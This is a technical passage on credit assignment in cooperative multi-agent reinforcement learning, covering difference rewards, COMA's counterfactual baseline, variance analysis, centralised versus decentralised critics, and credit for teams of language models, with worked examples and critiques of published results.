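The subtracted term does not depend on agent $i$'s own action, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ raises $R$ by the same amount. If the robots' default is the route without a delivery, $D_i$ is 1 for the good route and 0 for the bad one, and the other robots add no noise. Wolpert and Tumer named this the "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film. With an idle default, it is loosely the difference between $R$ and what $R$ would be if the agent "had never existed", in the words of *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011). In simulated computer networks, routers that learned from this utility achieved much better throughput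 than those using shortest-path routing.

A good default can be hard to find. In the breakfast game, if agent 1's default is pickles, the difference reward for cereal is 3 with milk and −1 with vodka, while the difference reward for pickles is always 0. The gradient samples then have a variance of 0.56, the same as with the shared reward and no baseline. Making cereal the default also gives 0.56. A default of serving no food gives 0.56 too if the shared reward for a breakfast without food is 0, because the difference reward then equals the shared reward.

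Wolpert and Tumer found that an "average" action usually made a better default than an idle one. They also derived the ideal version, the "aristocrat utility", which subtracts the average reward over all the agent's own actions, weighted by how likely it is to take each. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2003) tested it on choosing a set of noisy measuring devices whose errors cancel out, with a separate agent deciding whether to include each device. Agents that learned from the shared reward struggled. Those that used the aristocrat utility did best, and with 1,000 agents they beat a simple greedy search by a factor of about 20.

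That task has a known formula for the team's reward, so a program can calculate the reward for a different choice. Most tasks need a simulator that can return to the same state and try another action, with a separate run for each agent. The aristocrat utility also has a self-consistency problem, because it depends on the agent's current action probabilities, which change as soon as the agent starts to maximise it.

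### The counterfactual advantage

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the simulator with a centralised critic. Their method, COMA, trains each actor with the advantage

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i'))$$

The first term is the value of the actions the team took. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which averages the value over all the actions agent $i$ could have taken while the other agents' actions stay fixed. The difference between them has the form of the aristocrat utility, with long-run value in place of immediate reward.

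When agent 1 chooses cereal and agent 2 chooses vodka, agent 1's baseline holds the vodka fixed and averages over the food, which gives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and an advantage of −0.5. Agent 2's baseline holds the cereal fixed and averages over the drink, which gives (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 and an advantage of −1.5, so agent 2 receives three times as much blame.

| Breakfast | Reward | Ordinary advantage, both agents | Counterfactual, agent 1 | Counterfactual, agent 2 |
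|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickles, vodka | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Pickles, milk | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Cereal, vodka | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Cereal, milk | 3 | +2 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Each agent's credit measures the effect of changing only that agent's action, so the two credits do not add up to the ordinary advantage.

The counterfactual baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, by the same proof as for an ordinary baseline. Once the state, the histories and the other agents' actions are fixed, the baseline is a constant, so its average contribution to agent $i$'s gradient is zero. This removes the self-consistency problem, because the baseline can change with the policy without biasing the gradient. The proof requires the agents to choose independently, given their histories. If agent 2 saw the food before pouring the drink, fixing the drink would reveal something about agent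 1's choice, and agent 1's policy would no longer give the right probabilities for the average.

For cereal, agent 1's ordinary advantage is +2 or −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2.25. The counterfactual advantage is +1.5 or −0.5, with the same mean but a variance of 1. For pickles, though, using the counterfactual advantage raises the variance from 0.25 to 1. Averaged over both foods, the variance falls only from 1.25 to 1, and the variance of the gradient samples falls from 0.31 to 0.25.

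The improvement is small because the reward depends mainly on whether the food and drink match. The baseline removes the part of the reward that agent 1 cannot affect, which is small in this game but nearly all of the reward in the parcel example. In that example, the counterfactual advantage of the good route is exactly +0.5 whatever the other 100 robots do.

### Getting every alternative from one pass

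COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs, along with the true state and agent $i$'s own observation, so it needs only one output for each of agent $i$'s actions, rather than one for each joint action. With vodka as an input, a perfect critic for agent 1 outputs 1 for pickles and 0 for cereal. Averaging these outputs, weighted by agent 1's policy, gives the baseline of 0.5. Agent 1 served cereal, so the output for cereal is also the value of the action it took.

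One pass through the network therefore supplies both terms of the advantage. All the agents share one critic because they share a reward. Their passes can run together as a batch. Even with the smaller output layer, the critic still has to be accurate across all the joint actions, and it can do this only by generalising from the few it has data on.

COMA trains its critic on fresh episodes, so it needs neither importance weights nor fingerprints. The critic's training targets are weighted averages of returns of different lengths. An $n$-step return adds up $n$ real rewards and uses the critic's estimate for everything after them, and its weight is $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$. Foerster and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.8$, which puts 20% of the weight on the one-step return, 16% on the two-step return and so on. They found the results more sensitive to $\lambda$ than to any other setting.

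### The StarCraft experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four small StarCraft battles between equal teams. Researchers cannot easily reset StarCraft to a chosen state and replay it, so they could not use a simulator to compute difference rewards. Each unit saw only as far as it could shoot. At every step, the team's reward was the damage it inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus 10 points for each kill. A win added 200 points plus the team's remaining health.

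They ran each method 35 times on each map, pausing training every 100 episodes to play 200 test episodes. The table shows the mean win rate (%) at the end of training.

| Method | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons and 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded heuristic | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |
| Independent critics, $V$ only | 47 | 63 | 18 | 27 |
| Independent critics, $Q$ | 56 | 58 | 57 | 19 |
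| Central critic, $V$ only | 83 | 67 | 65 | 36 |
| Central critic, $Q - V$ | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |

The methods in the last two rows both use a central $Q$ but subtract different baselines from it, so comparing them isolates the effect of the counterfactual baseline. COMA gained 4, 10, 6 and 8 percentage points over the central $Q - V$ critic, or 7 on average. Judging by the published 95% intervals, the gain on the first map could be chance, the gain on the second is borderline, and the other two are clearer. Replacing independent $Q$ critics with the central $Q - V$ critic gained about 20 points on average, so most of COMA's advantage over independent learning came from centralising the critic.

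Even the 7 points may not all come from better credit assignment. The $Q - V$ method learns $Q$ and $V$ separately, so their errors need not cancel. COMA subtracts a baseline calculated from the same $Q$, so an error that affects all of an agent's actions equally cancels out.

The heuristic runs the units into range and has them attack one enemy at a time. On the fourth map it won 63% of battles, while COMA won 47% on average and 65% in its best run. Foerster and colleagues describe COMA as competitive with centralised controllers that see the whole map, but this comparison uses COMA's best runs, and the strongest such controller had won 90% on the fourth map. Foerster and colleagues also tuned the settings on the five-marine map, which may have helped COMA and the other methods unequally on the other maps.

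### Where the method is weak

Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA's gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero as training continues. This does not guarantee that the team plays well, because the gradient is also zero for a pair of agents that always chooses pickles with vodka.

The proof also relies on assumptions that the experiments didn't fully meet. It needs a critic that is "compatible" with the policy, which in the standard theory means linear in $\nabla \log \pi$, whereas the StarCraft critic was an ordinary multi-layer network. The proof sets $\lambda$ to 1 and requires the policy to change much more slowly than the critic. It also treats the team's policy as a function of the true state, which is valid only with full observability. Under partial observability, a critic given the state but not the agents' histories can bias the gradient.

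Another weakness is that the critic has to estimate the value of actions nobody took. If each breakfast agent picks its half of the best pair 2% of the time, cereal with milk occurs once in 2,500 episodes, so the critic's estimate for it is largely a guess. An error in the baseline does limited harm. Because the policy gives cereal a weight of 2%, an error of 1 in cereal's value moves the baseline by only 0.02, and the expected gradient is the same even if the baseline is wrong. But when agent 1 does serve cereal with milk, the critic's estimate becomes the first term of the advantage, and an error there can push the policy in the wrong direction.

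COMA's signal also shrinks as policies become deterministic. If agent 1 serves cereal 99% of the time and agent 2 pours milk, the baseline is 2.97 and the advantage of cereal is only 0.03. Foerster and colleagues attribute COMA's more stable training, compared with the central $V$ critic, to this effect. But a settled agent also learns little from its usual action when its partner changes. If agent 2 switches to vodka, agent 1 receives an advantage of −0.01 for cereal in 99% of episodes and +0.99 for pickles in the other 1%, so almost everything it can learn about the change comes from that 1%.

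To keep producing such episodes, the StarCraft agents chose every action with a probability of at least $\epsilon/|A_i|$, where $|A_i|$ is the number of actions and $\epsilon$ fell from 0.5 to 0.02 over 750 episodes. This was not enough for larger teams. Foerster and colleagues also tried critics that split the value by agent, and concluded that the obstacle was exploration, not the size of the critic. A counterfactual baseline can assign credit only for joint actions that the team tries or that the critic can predict.

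### How much noise the baseline removes

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out how much noise other agents add to agent $i$'s gradient. They compared a joint critic with an individual critic that averages over the other agents' actions, and assumed that both give exact values. With no baseline, the joint critic's extra variance is at most

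$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon_{\max} B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest advantage that any one agent's action can have when the others' actions are fixed, and $B_i$ is the largest size of $\nabla \log \pi_i$. With COMA's baseline, the limit is $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, where $\epsilon_i$ is the largest such advantage for agent $i$ alone. The number of agents no longer appears in the limit, but the limit can still be large if one agent's action can determine whether the team succeeds, for example by reversing its partners' mistakes.

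In the breakfast game with random choices, the variance of the gradient samples is 0.25 for an individual critic without a baseline, 0.56 for a joint critic without one, and 0.25 for COMA. Compared with the individual critic, the joint critic therefore adds 0.31 without the baseline and 0 with it, both within the limit of 0.56 that the formulas give for two agents. The formulas give only upper limits, so they do not prove that the noise in a given task grows with the size of the team. The comparison also favours COMA, because an individual critic can have a baseline too. Subtracting the average reward of 1 from its values makes every gradient sample 0.25, which reduces the variance to zero, but those values go out of date as agent 2 learns.

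Kuba and colleagues also split the variance at each time step into the parts due to the state, the other agents' actions and the agent's own action. A baseline affects only the last part. The variance of 0.25 that remains under COMA in the breakfast game comes entirely from agent 2's coin toss, so no baseline can reduce it.

COMA's baseline does not always minimise the part it can affect. The best choice weights each action's value by its probability and by the squared size of its gradient term:

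$$b^* = \frac{\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i) \rVert^2\, Q(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i)}{\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i) \rVert^2}$$

Suppose agent 1 now serves cereal 90% of the time and agent 2 has poured milk. The gradient term is +0.1 for cereal and −0.9 for pickles, so the squared terms are 0.01 and 0.81. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.009 and 0.081, so pickles account for 90% of the total.

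| Baseline | Value | Sample after cereal | Sample after pickles | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.008 |
| COMA | 2.7 | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.52 |
| Optimal | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |

All three rows have a mean of 0.27, but using COMA's baseline is much noisier than using none, because it leaves almost no signal for cereal and concentrates the whole correction in the rare episodes with pickles. In an example with three actions, Kuba and colleagues found that the optimal baseline reduced the variance from 1,015 under COMA to 673.

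A policy network may have tens of thousands of parameters, so calculating the size of the gradient for every action takes a lot of computation. Kuba and colleagues therefore use the gradient with respect to the network's final outputs, of which there are about as many as there are actions. On three easy StarCraft maps, this version of the baseline improved COMA's rewards and made its training steadier. They did not test COMA on the harder maps because it performs badly there. Added to a multi-agent version of PPO, the baseline raised the win rate on one hard map from zero to about 90%. That PPO had to use a $Q$ critic and do without the usual method of estimating advantages, so the zero is not what a standard version would score. The optimal baseline also gives the most weight to rare actions, whose values the critic estimates least accurately. The resulting errors in the baseline do not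 bias the gradient, but they make the baseline less useful.

### Splitting the joint value instead

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes counterfactual baselines as widely used and cites COMA as the standard example. The main alternative is value factorisation, which builds credit assignment into the critic's structure.

The simplest form, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds up one value per agent. If both breakfast agents choose at random, the sum that best fits the four payoffs gives 2 for cereal with milk, 0 for pickles with vodka and 1 for each of the other two breakfasts. All four values are wrong by 1, but cereal still comes out 1 higher than pickles, which is the correct average difference when the other agent chooses at random. Agent 1's gradient is therefore correct and free of noise from agent 2.

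However, the correct difference depends on agent 2's current policy. An additive critic removes the partners' noise by averaging over their behaviour, so its values go out of date as an independent learner's do.

QMIX, with its monotonic mixing network, can represent more games than VDN, though still not the breakfast game. DOP brings an additive critic to policy gradients:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i w_i(\mathbf{h})\, Q_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i) + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad w_i > 0$$

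The weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$ depend on the histories $\mathbf{h}$ but not on the actions. Each actor's gradient uses only its own $Q_i$, so a partner's bad action does not directly lower the signal for an agent's good action. This can happen in COMA, where agent 1 receives −0.5 for cereal whenever agent 2 pours vodka, although cereal is the better food on average.

Wang, Deng and Ren (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition*, tried to get the same protection from a more flexible critic. Their method samples many joint actions from the current policies, scores them with a QMIX-style critic and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Each actor then raises the probability of its own action in those joint actions. If the critic ranks cereal with milk first, agent 1 learns from that breakfast and ignores the ones spoiled by vodka. They report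 better results than earlier methods on StarCraft and on a predator–prey task with continuous actions. A possible weakness is that this selection also favours joint actions that the critic overrates.

### Credit in teams of language models

Language models in a team often write in turn, and each one reads the earlier messages. COMA's baseline can then include alternatives that are impossible. Suppose agent 2 sees the food and always pours the matching drink, so cereal always earns 3 and pickles always earn 1. COMA would compare cereal and milk with pickles and milk, a breakfast that never occurs. If agent 1 serves cereal 90% of the time, COMA calculates an advantage of +0.3 for cereal and +0.9 for pickles, and the expected gradient pushes agent 1 towards pickles, the worse food. A correct comparison has to include agent 2's response to the new choice.

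Text also makes that comparison easier. If a log contains everything the later agents read, a program can return to any message, replace it and rerun those agents. Chen, Sun and colleagues built a method called C3 on this idea in *The Trace Is the State* (2026). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other method in its collection that estimates counterfactual credit for single messages.

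In the main experiment, a Reasoner writes a plan for a mathematics problem and an Actor writes the solution. C3 samples two plans and four solutions for each. A plan's advantage is the average score of its solutions minus the average for the other plan's. If three of the first plan's four solutions are correct and one of the second's, the plans receive +0.5 and −0.5. A solution's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three solutions for the same plan, so under the first plan a correct solution receives 1 − 2/3 ≈ +0.33 and the incorrect one receives 0 − 1 = −1. This average is called a leave-one-out baseline because it excludes the solution being scored, which keeps that solution's score from affecting its own baseline.

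Chen and colleagues compared C3 with two methods that run the whole team eight times per problem. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, learns a centralised critic. MAGRPO scores each run relative to the others and gives every message in the run that score. All three methods started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five training runs, with messages limited to 512 tokens (short pieces of text).

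| Benchmark | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| CMATH | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

Only the gain on MATH500 is clearly more than chance, and much of it may come from the length limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5% on MATH500, higher than any trained team scored with a limit of 512. Training at the longer limit raised this to 89.5% with C3 and 88.9% with MAPPO, based on one trained model each. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training collapsed. C3 did use 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, because it reuses each plan for four solutions and writes 10 messages per problem instead of 16.

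A separate test bears more directly on COMA's central idea of using a critic to estimate the value of actions nobody took. Chen and colleagues scored four alternative plans for each of a set of problems by running every plan 16 more times. C3's ranking, based on four runs per plan, correlated at 0.69 with these reference scores, close to the 0.73 correlation between two such sets of scores. A critic trained on C3's data reached only 0.29, and four times as much data did not close the gap. The critic was a small language model trained on 400 problems in the first test, so a larger one might do better. It would still need to evaluate a whole written plan, which is much harder than choosing among a few StarCraft commands.

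In longer chains of agents, there can be little credit to measure. Chen and colleagues split each plan's runs in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's alternatives in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 in the two-agent team, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Noise roughly doubled between the shortest and longest chains, but the true differences between alternatives shrank by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restated the problem, so its wording hardly affected the answer.

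Some methods save computation by avoiding some of these reruns. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) credit a "Thinker" with the team's score minus the score of a "Solver" working alone. This is a difference reward in which the Thinker's default action is to do nothing. On MATH500, the method beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points across four models, but on another benchmark one model's score fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used more computation than the shared-reward version.

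*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) fits an additive reward model to existing runs. It then samples how later agents would respond to a different action and scores the result with the model, without further calls to the real reward. On a coding task, the method's shortfall from the best possible reward during training was 61% smaller than with a shared score. On science questions, it was 17% smaller than with the best other method without a critic. Like VDN, the basic additive model cannot represent a reward that depends on a match between two agents. *COSAC* handles such cases by adding terms for pairs of agents.

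C3 makes no assumption about the form of the reward, but it requires a complete log. The log must include tool results, stored memory and decisions about which agent writes next, unless the program can draw them again at random. If an agent changes a live database or sends an email, restoring the text does not undo the action, so the rerun starts from a different situation.

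## Choosing what the critic may see: own history, all histories or the true state

Engineers who train agents in a simulator tend to give a centralised critic everything available, because the extra information takes almost no effort to get. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and its extended version, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examine this practice with proofs and experiments. Together, they compare decentralised critics, which see one agent's history, with centralised critics that see all the agents' histories, the true state, or both.

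### Why both kinds of critic push in the same direction

The analysis starts from a policy gradient in which the critic's action value multiplies $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. By Theorem 1, a decentralised critic and a centralised critic that sees all histories give agent $i$ the same expected gradient once both critics have converged to the correct values for the current policies.

The proof has two steps. The decentralised value is the average of the centralised value over everything agent $i$ cannot see:

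$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,\big]$$

In the breakfast game with random choices, cereal's individual value of 1.5 is the average of 3 and 0. For longer tasks, the proof shows that the corresponding average is the only solution to the equation that defines the decentralised value (reward now plus discounted value later).

The second step uses the fact that $\nabla \log \pi_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action. It is therefore a constant while the average runs over the partners:

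$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\,\nabla \log \pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i]\,\nabla \log \pi_i\,\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i, a_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_i\big]$$

Either critic pushes agent 1 towards cereal by 0.25 on average. The centralised critic has a separate entry for the best joint action, but agent 1's gradient averages that entry with the bad ones, weighted by how often agent 2 currently chooses each action. A centralised critic therefore does not help a team leave a shadowed equilibrium, and in 50 runs of the climbing game the agents never reached the best outcome with either kind of critic.

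The theorem applies to methods that learn from fresh episodes. It does not cover MADDPG, whose actor update uses the critic's gradient and partners' actions from earlier episodes.

### Where the extra variance comes from

Theorem 2 states that the centralised critic's gradient samples have at least as much variance as the decentralised critic's. Their means are equal, so only the average squares can differ. For a given history and action of agent $i$, the decentralised critic contributes the square of an average and the centralised critic contributes an average of squares, which is never smaller. The difference in variance is

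$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi_i \rVert^2\,\big]$$

The centralised critic scores cereal at 3 or 0, with a variance of 2.25, while the decentralised critic always scores it at 1.5. The centralised critic scores pickles at 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.25. The mean of the two variances is 1.25. Multiplying this by the squared gradient term, 0.25, gives 0.31, the same extra variance as in the comparison with COMA's baseline.

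All of that variance comes from agent 2's choice of drink. In partially observable tasks, the partners' observations add more. In the extended paper's Guess Game, two agents each see a random bit and then choose a bit. The team earns 10 if both choices match the other agent's observation, −10 if neither does and 0 otherwise. If both agents choose at random, a decentralised critic values every action at 0. A centralised critic values the same action at 10, 0 or −10, with a variance of 50. The paper presents this as variance from observations, but when the choices are random, only half of it comes from observations. Whether agent 1's guess is right depends on what agent 2 saw, which contributes 25, and agent 2's guess contributes the other 25.

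Theorem 2 also depends on how the actor uses the critic. Many programs learn only the state or history value $V$ and train the actor on the temporal-difference error. In the breakfast game that error is the reward minus 1, so cereal scores +2 or −1 with either critic, and the variances are identical. The reward depends on agent 2's coin toss, and a decentralised $V$ cannot average that out. Only an action-value critic gives the steady 1.5. The extended paper's pseudocode uses $V$, so the theorem may not describe the noise in its larger experiments.

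### Critics that are still learning

In practice, critics never converge, because the policies they evaluate keep changing. Both papers acknowledge this. It is the best argument for centralised critics, which can learn the four breakfast payoffs from a few samples and don't have to relearn them when agent 2's policy changes.

Suppose agent 2's probability of choosing milk has just risen from 0.1 to 0.5. The decentralised critic still values cereal at 0.3 and pickles at 0.9, so agent 1's expected gradient is −0.15, towards pickles, when it should be +0.25, towards cereal. The centralised critic gives the correct average immediately, but its gradient samples have a variance of 0.56, compared with 0.09 for the decentralised critic.

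| Samples in the batch | Squared error, decentralised | Squared error, centralised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.006 |

Averaging over a batch reduces variance but not bias. The decentralised critic's biased estimate is still closer on average with one sample, but the centralised critic is far more accurate with large batches.

Both papers therefore describe the choice as a trade-off between bias in the critic and variance in the actor's updates. The centralised critic's advantage is smaller in longer tasks, as in the two-round breakfast game. Identical agents can also share one decentralised critic, whose input does not grow with the number of agents.

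### Why the true state is not enough

The state is usually shorter than the agents' histories and easier to learn from. After COMA, many methods gave the critic the state instead of the histories. The extended paper proves that this can bias the gradient. An agent's future choices depend on its history, so the value of a situation does too. Two joint histories can imply the same probabilities for the state but have different values because the agents act differently after each. A state-based critic's estimate, averaged over the possible states, is the same for both.

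The paper's example is Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step, an agent can listen or open a door. If both listen, the team receives a reward of −2, and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening a door ends the episode. The team's reward is 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors.

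Suppose both agents listen twice, and each then opens the door away from the side where it heard the tiger more often, choosing at random if it heard one of each. Each agent picks the safe door with probability 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.85. Without discounting, the final step is worth

$$0.7225 \times 20 - 0.0225 \times 50 - 0.255 \times 100 = -12.175$$

The two listens cost 4, so joint listening at the start is worth −16.175.

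Now suppose each agent has heard the tiger on the left twice. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.999. If they listen once more, the result cannot change either agent's majority, so both will open the right-hand door. Joint listening is now worth −2 + 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 50 = 17.93. The paper gives 19.93, which seems to omit the −2 penalty for listening.

A state-based critic has one value for both situations, because the state records only where the tiger is. Under this policy the agents listen on two steps out of three, so a bootstrapped critic learns as if every listen had a 2/3 chance of leading to another. Its value $x$ for joint listening satisfies

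$$x = -2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x + \tfrac{1}{3}(-12.175)$$

which gives $x$ = −18.175. This is the value of listening three times, although the policy never listens more than twice. Training the critic on complete returns would give −15.175, the average over the two listening steps, but that is still a single number for every history.

The error discourages the agents from gathering information. After two hearings, a third would raise each agent's chance of picking the safe door from 0.85 to 0.94. This raises the average value of the final step from −12.2 to +6.0, or +4.0 after subtracting the penalty for the extra listen. The state-based critic values the extra listen at −18.2, which is lower than its value for opening the doors immediately. Adding the step number to the state would not fix this, because the critic's input still would not distinguish matching hearings from conflicting ones.

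The paper's numerical example of a biased gradient contains another slip. In the example, agent 1 opens the right-hand door after hearing the tiger on the left twice, and the paper gives the average value of this action as −0.854 from histories and 4.465 from states. Opening a door ends the episode, so either critic should return the reward, and both averages should be about −0.85. The bias affects the value of listening instead. The paper's general proof does not rely on this example.

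In many popular benchmarks the bias is small, because an agent's latest observation contains nearly everything it needs to choose well. In StarCraft, units too far away for an agent to see rarely affect its best action, and COMA did best with a state-based critic on most of the maps in the extended paper. The bias can even help by accident, as in Move Box, where two agents can push a heavy box to a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100. A state-based critic led the team to the far target, while critics based on histories led it to the near one.

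### Giving the critic both

A critic that sees the histories and the state avoids the bias. Its values average to the correct ones:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) \mid \mathbf{h}\,\big]$$

The histories determine how the agents will act, and the state adds only facts the agents do not know. After both agents have each heard the tiger on the left twice, a critic that sees both the histories and the state values joint listening at 18 if the tiger is on the left and −52 if it is on the right. Weighted by the probabilities of those two positions, 0.999 and 0.001, these values average to 17.93.

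This critic takes the histories and the state together as input. With exact values, it gives the noisiest gradient of the unbiased critics, because its score also varies with the hidden state. In practice, the state makes the values easier to learn, and the extended paper recommends this critic as the default for an unfamiliar task.

Liu, Li and Amato (2026), in *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea to train agents that search simulated buildings for objects. One agent may have a camera and another only microphones. The critic receives both agents' encoded histories, the listening agent's estimates of what the targets are and where they are, and the true positions of everything. The agents remember only their last few observations, and the critic gets the same limited memory. This is enough because the critic needs only the part of the history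 that the agents use to choose their actions.

### What happened in the experiments

The two papers mostly ran each method 20 times per task. On many tasks, including StarCraft battles, predator–prey and pushing small boxes, centralised and decentralised critics based on histories performed about equally well. In the COMA experiments, central critics beat independent ones by about 20 percentage points, but the central critics also saw the true state, so some of the gain may have come from the state and not from pooling the agents' information.

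Where the results differed, the centralised critic usually did worse. In Dec-Tiger, teams trained with it stopped listening and opened a prearranged door at the first step, which earns −15 on average. Teams with decentralised critics did better. In Cleaner, two agents earn rewards for reaching new parts of a maze with two separate paths, so they should take one each. With a centralised critic, both took the longer path. In three navigation tasks, some runs with a centralised critic did not reliably reach the best solution.

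In Capture Target, which tests the effect of size, two agents have to catch a moving target at the same moment on grids from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12. The centralised critic fell behind as the grid grew. The 2021 paper attributes this to variance from the partner's observations and says that a larger grid increases nothing else. But a larger grid also gives the centralised critic many more joint histories to learn, which could produce the same result. Using larger batches for the actor alone would show which explanation is right, because it would reduce the variance without helping the critic.

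The history-and-state critic matched the others on most tasks. It was clearly better on predator–prey, especially late in training.

### Averaging over the other players' actions

A learner can keep the centralised critic's accurate values and remove some of the noise by averaging those values over the actions other players might take. Fan and Farina (2026) do this for competitive games such as poker in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*.

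Their target is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to compute advantages in PPO. GAE adds up the temporal-difference errors over the rest of the episode, giving later ones less weight. Each error depends partly on which action a player happened to pick. In a single-agent task, this randomness mostly fades as the policy settles. In poker it cannot, because a good player has to stay unpredictable, so the errors remain noisy even when the critic's state values are exact.

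Fan and Farina's estimator, Q-boosting, uses a centralised action-value critic and replaces each sampled next action with an average over the policy:

$$\delta^+_t = r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\,Q(s_{t+1}, a') - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

$$\hat A_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t)\,Q(s_t, a) + \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta^+_{t+k}$$

The method treats simultaneous moves as a sequence in which later players cannot see earlier moves, and chance events as the moves of an extra player. If $Q$ is exact, every $\delta^+$ is zero and the noise from future actions disappears. If $Q$ is wrong, the sum corrects for the error using real rewards, and with $\lambda = 1$ the expected gradient is correct no matter how wrong the critic is. Fan and Farina use $\lambda = 0.95$.

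If agent 1 moves first in the breakfast game, GAE with $\lambda = 1$ gives cereal an advantage of +2 or −1, depending on the drink. Q-boosting averages over the drink and always gives +0.5, as a converged decentralised critic would. Agent 2 benefits less because Q-boosting averages only over future actions, and agent 1 has already chosen. Agent 2's advantage for milk is therefore +1.5 after cereal and −0.5 after pickles, the same as in COMA.

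Fan and Farina put this estimator into PPO and tested it on three games small enough for them to measure exploitability, which is the average amount a player could gain by switching to a perfect counter-strategy. Exploitability was more than 15% lower than with any of the four other methods, including PPO with independent critics and MAPPO, while using about 5% more computation. They ran each method with five seeds and matched training settings.

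The results in larger games are less direct evidence for the estimator, because the opponents differ from the new agent in more than the estimator. In the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, the new agent beat PerfectDou, the previous best, by 0.152 points per deal, with a standard error of 0.004. In two-player no-limit poker, it beat the program Slumbot by 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with an uncertainty of 19. Fan and Farina do not consider the poker result decisive.

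Computing the average requires a value for every available action. To make this practical in Dou Dizhu, Fan and Farina split each play into smaller decisions, which cut the maximum number of options from 27,472 to 35. A similar average over the joint actions of ten robots would have to be estimated by sampling.

### Teammates that the program does not train

Some agents must work with partners that were not trained alongside them. A simulator can still record what those partners saw and did. In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the critic should have that record during training, even though the actors never will.

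In their worked example, six agents each choose 0 or 1 at every step and earn a reward of 1 if all six match. The program controls two of them, which both choose 0 with probability 0.8 and otherwise both choose 1. The other four come from one of two equally likely teams. In one team, each agent chooses 0 with probability 0.9. In the other, each chooses 1 with probability 0.75.

A critic that receives input from only the controlled agents predicts a reward of 0.296 per step and uses this as the baseline in every episode. A critic that receives the other four agents' histories can identify the team, so it uses a baseline of 0.525 for the first team and 0.067 for the second. The advantage of choosing 0 averages 0.034 with either critic, but its variance falls from 0.221 to 0.124 when the critic receives the other agents' histories.

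This result differs from Theorem 2, where more information meant more noise, because the critic is used differently. In Theorem 2, the critic's value is the score that multiplies the gradient, so any extra detail makes the score vary more. Here the score comes from the sampled outcome, which is noisy with either critic, and the critic supplies a baseline that cancels part of the noise.

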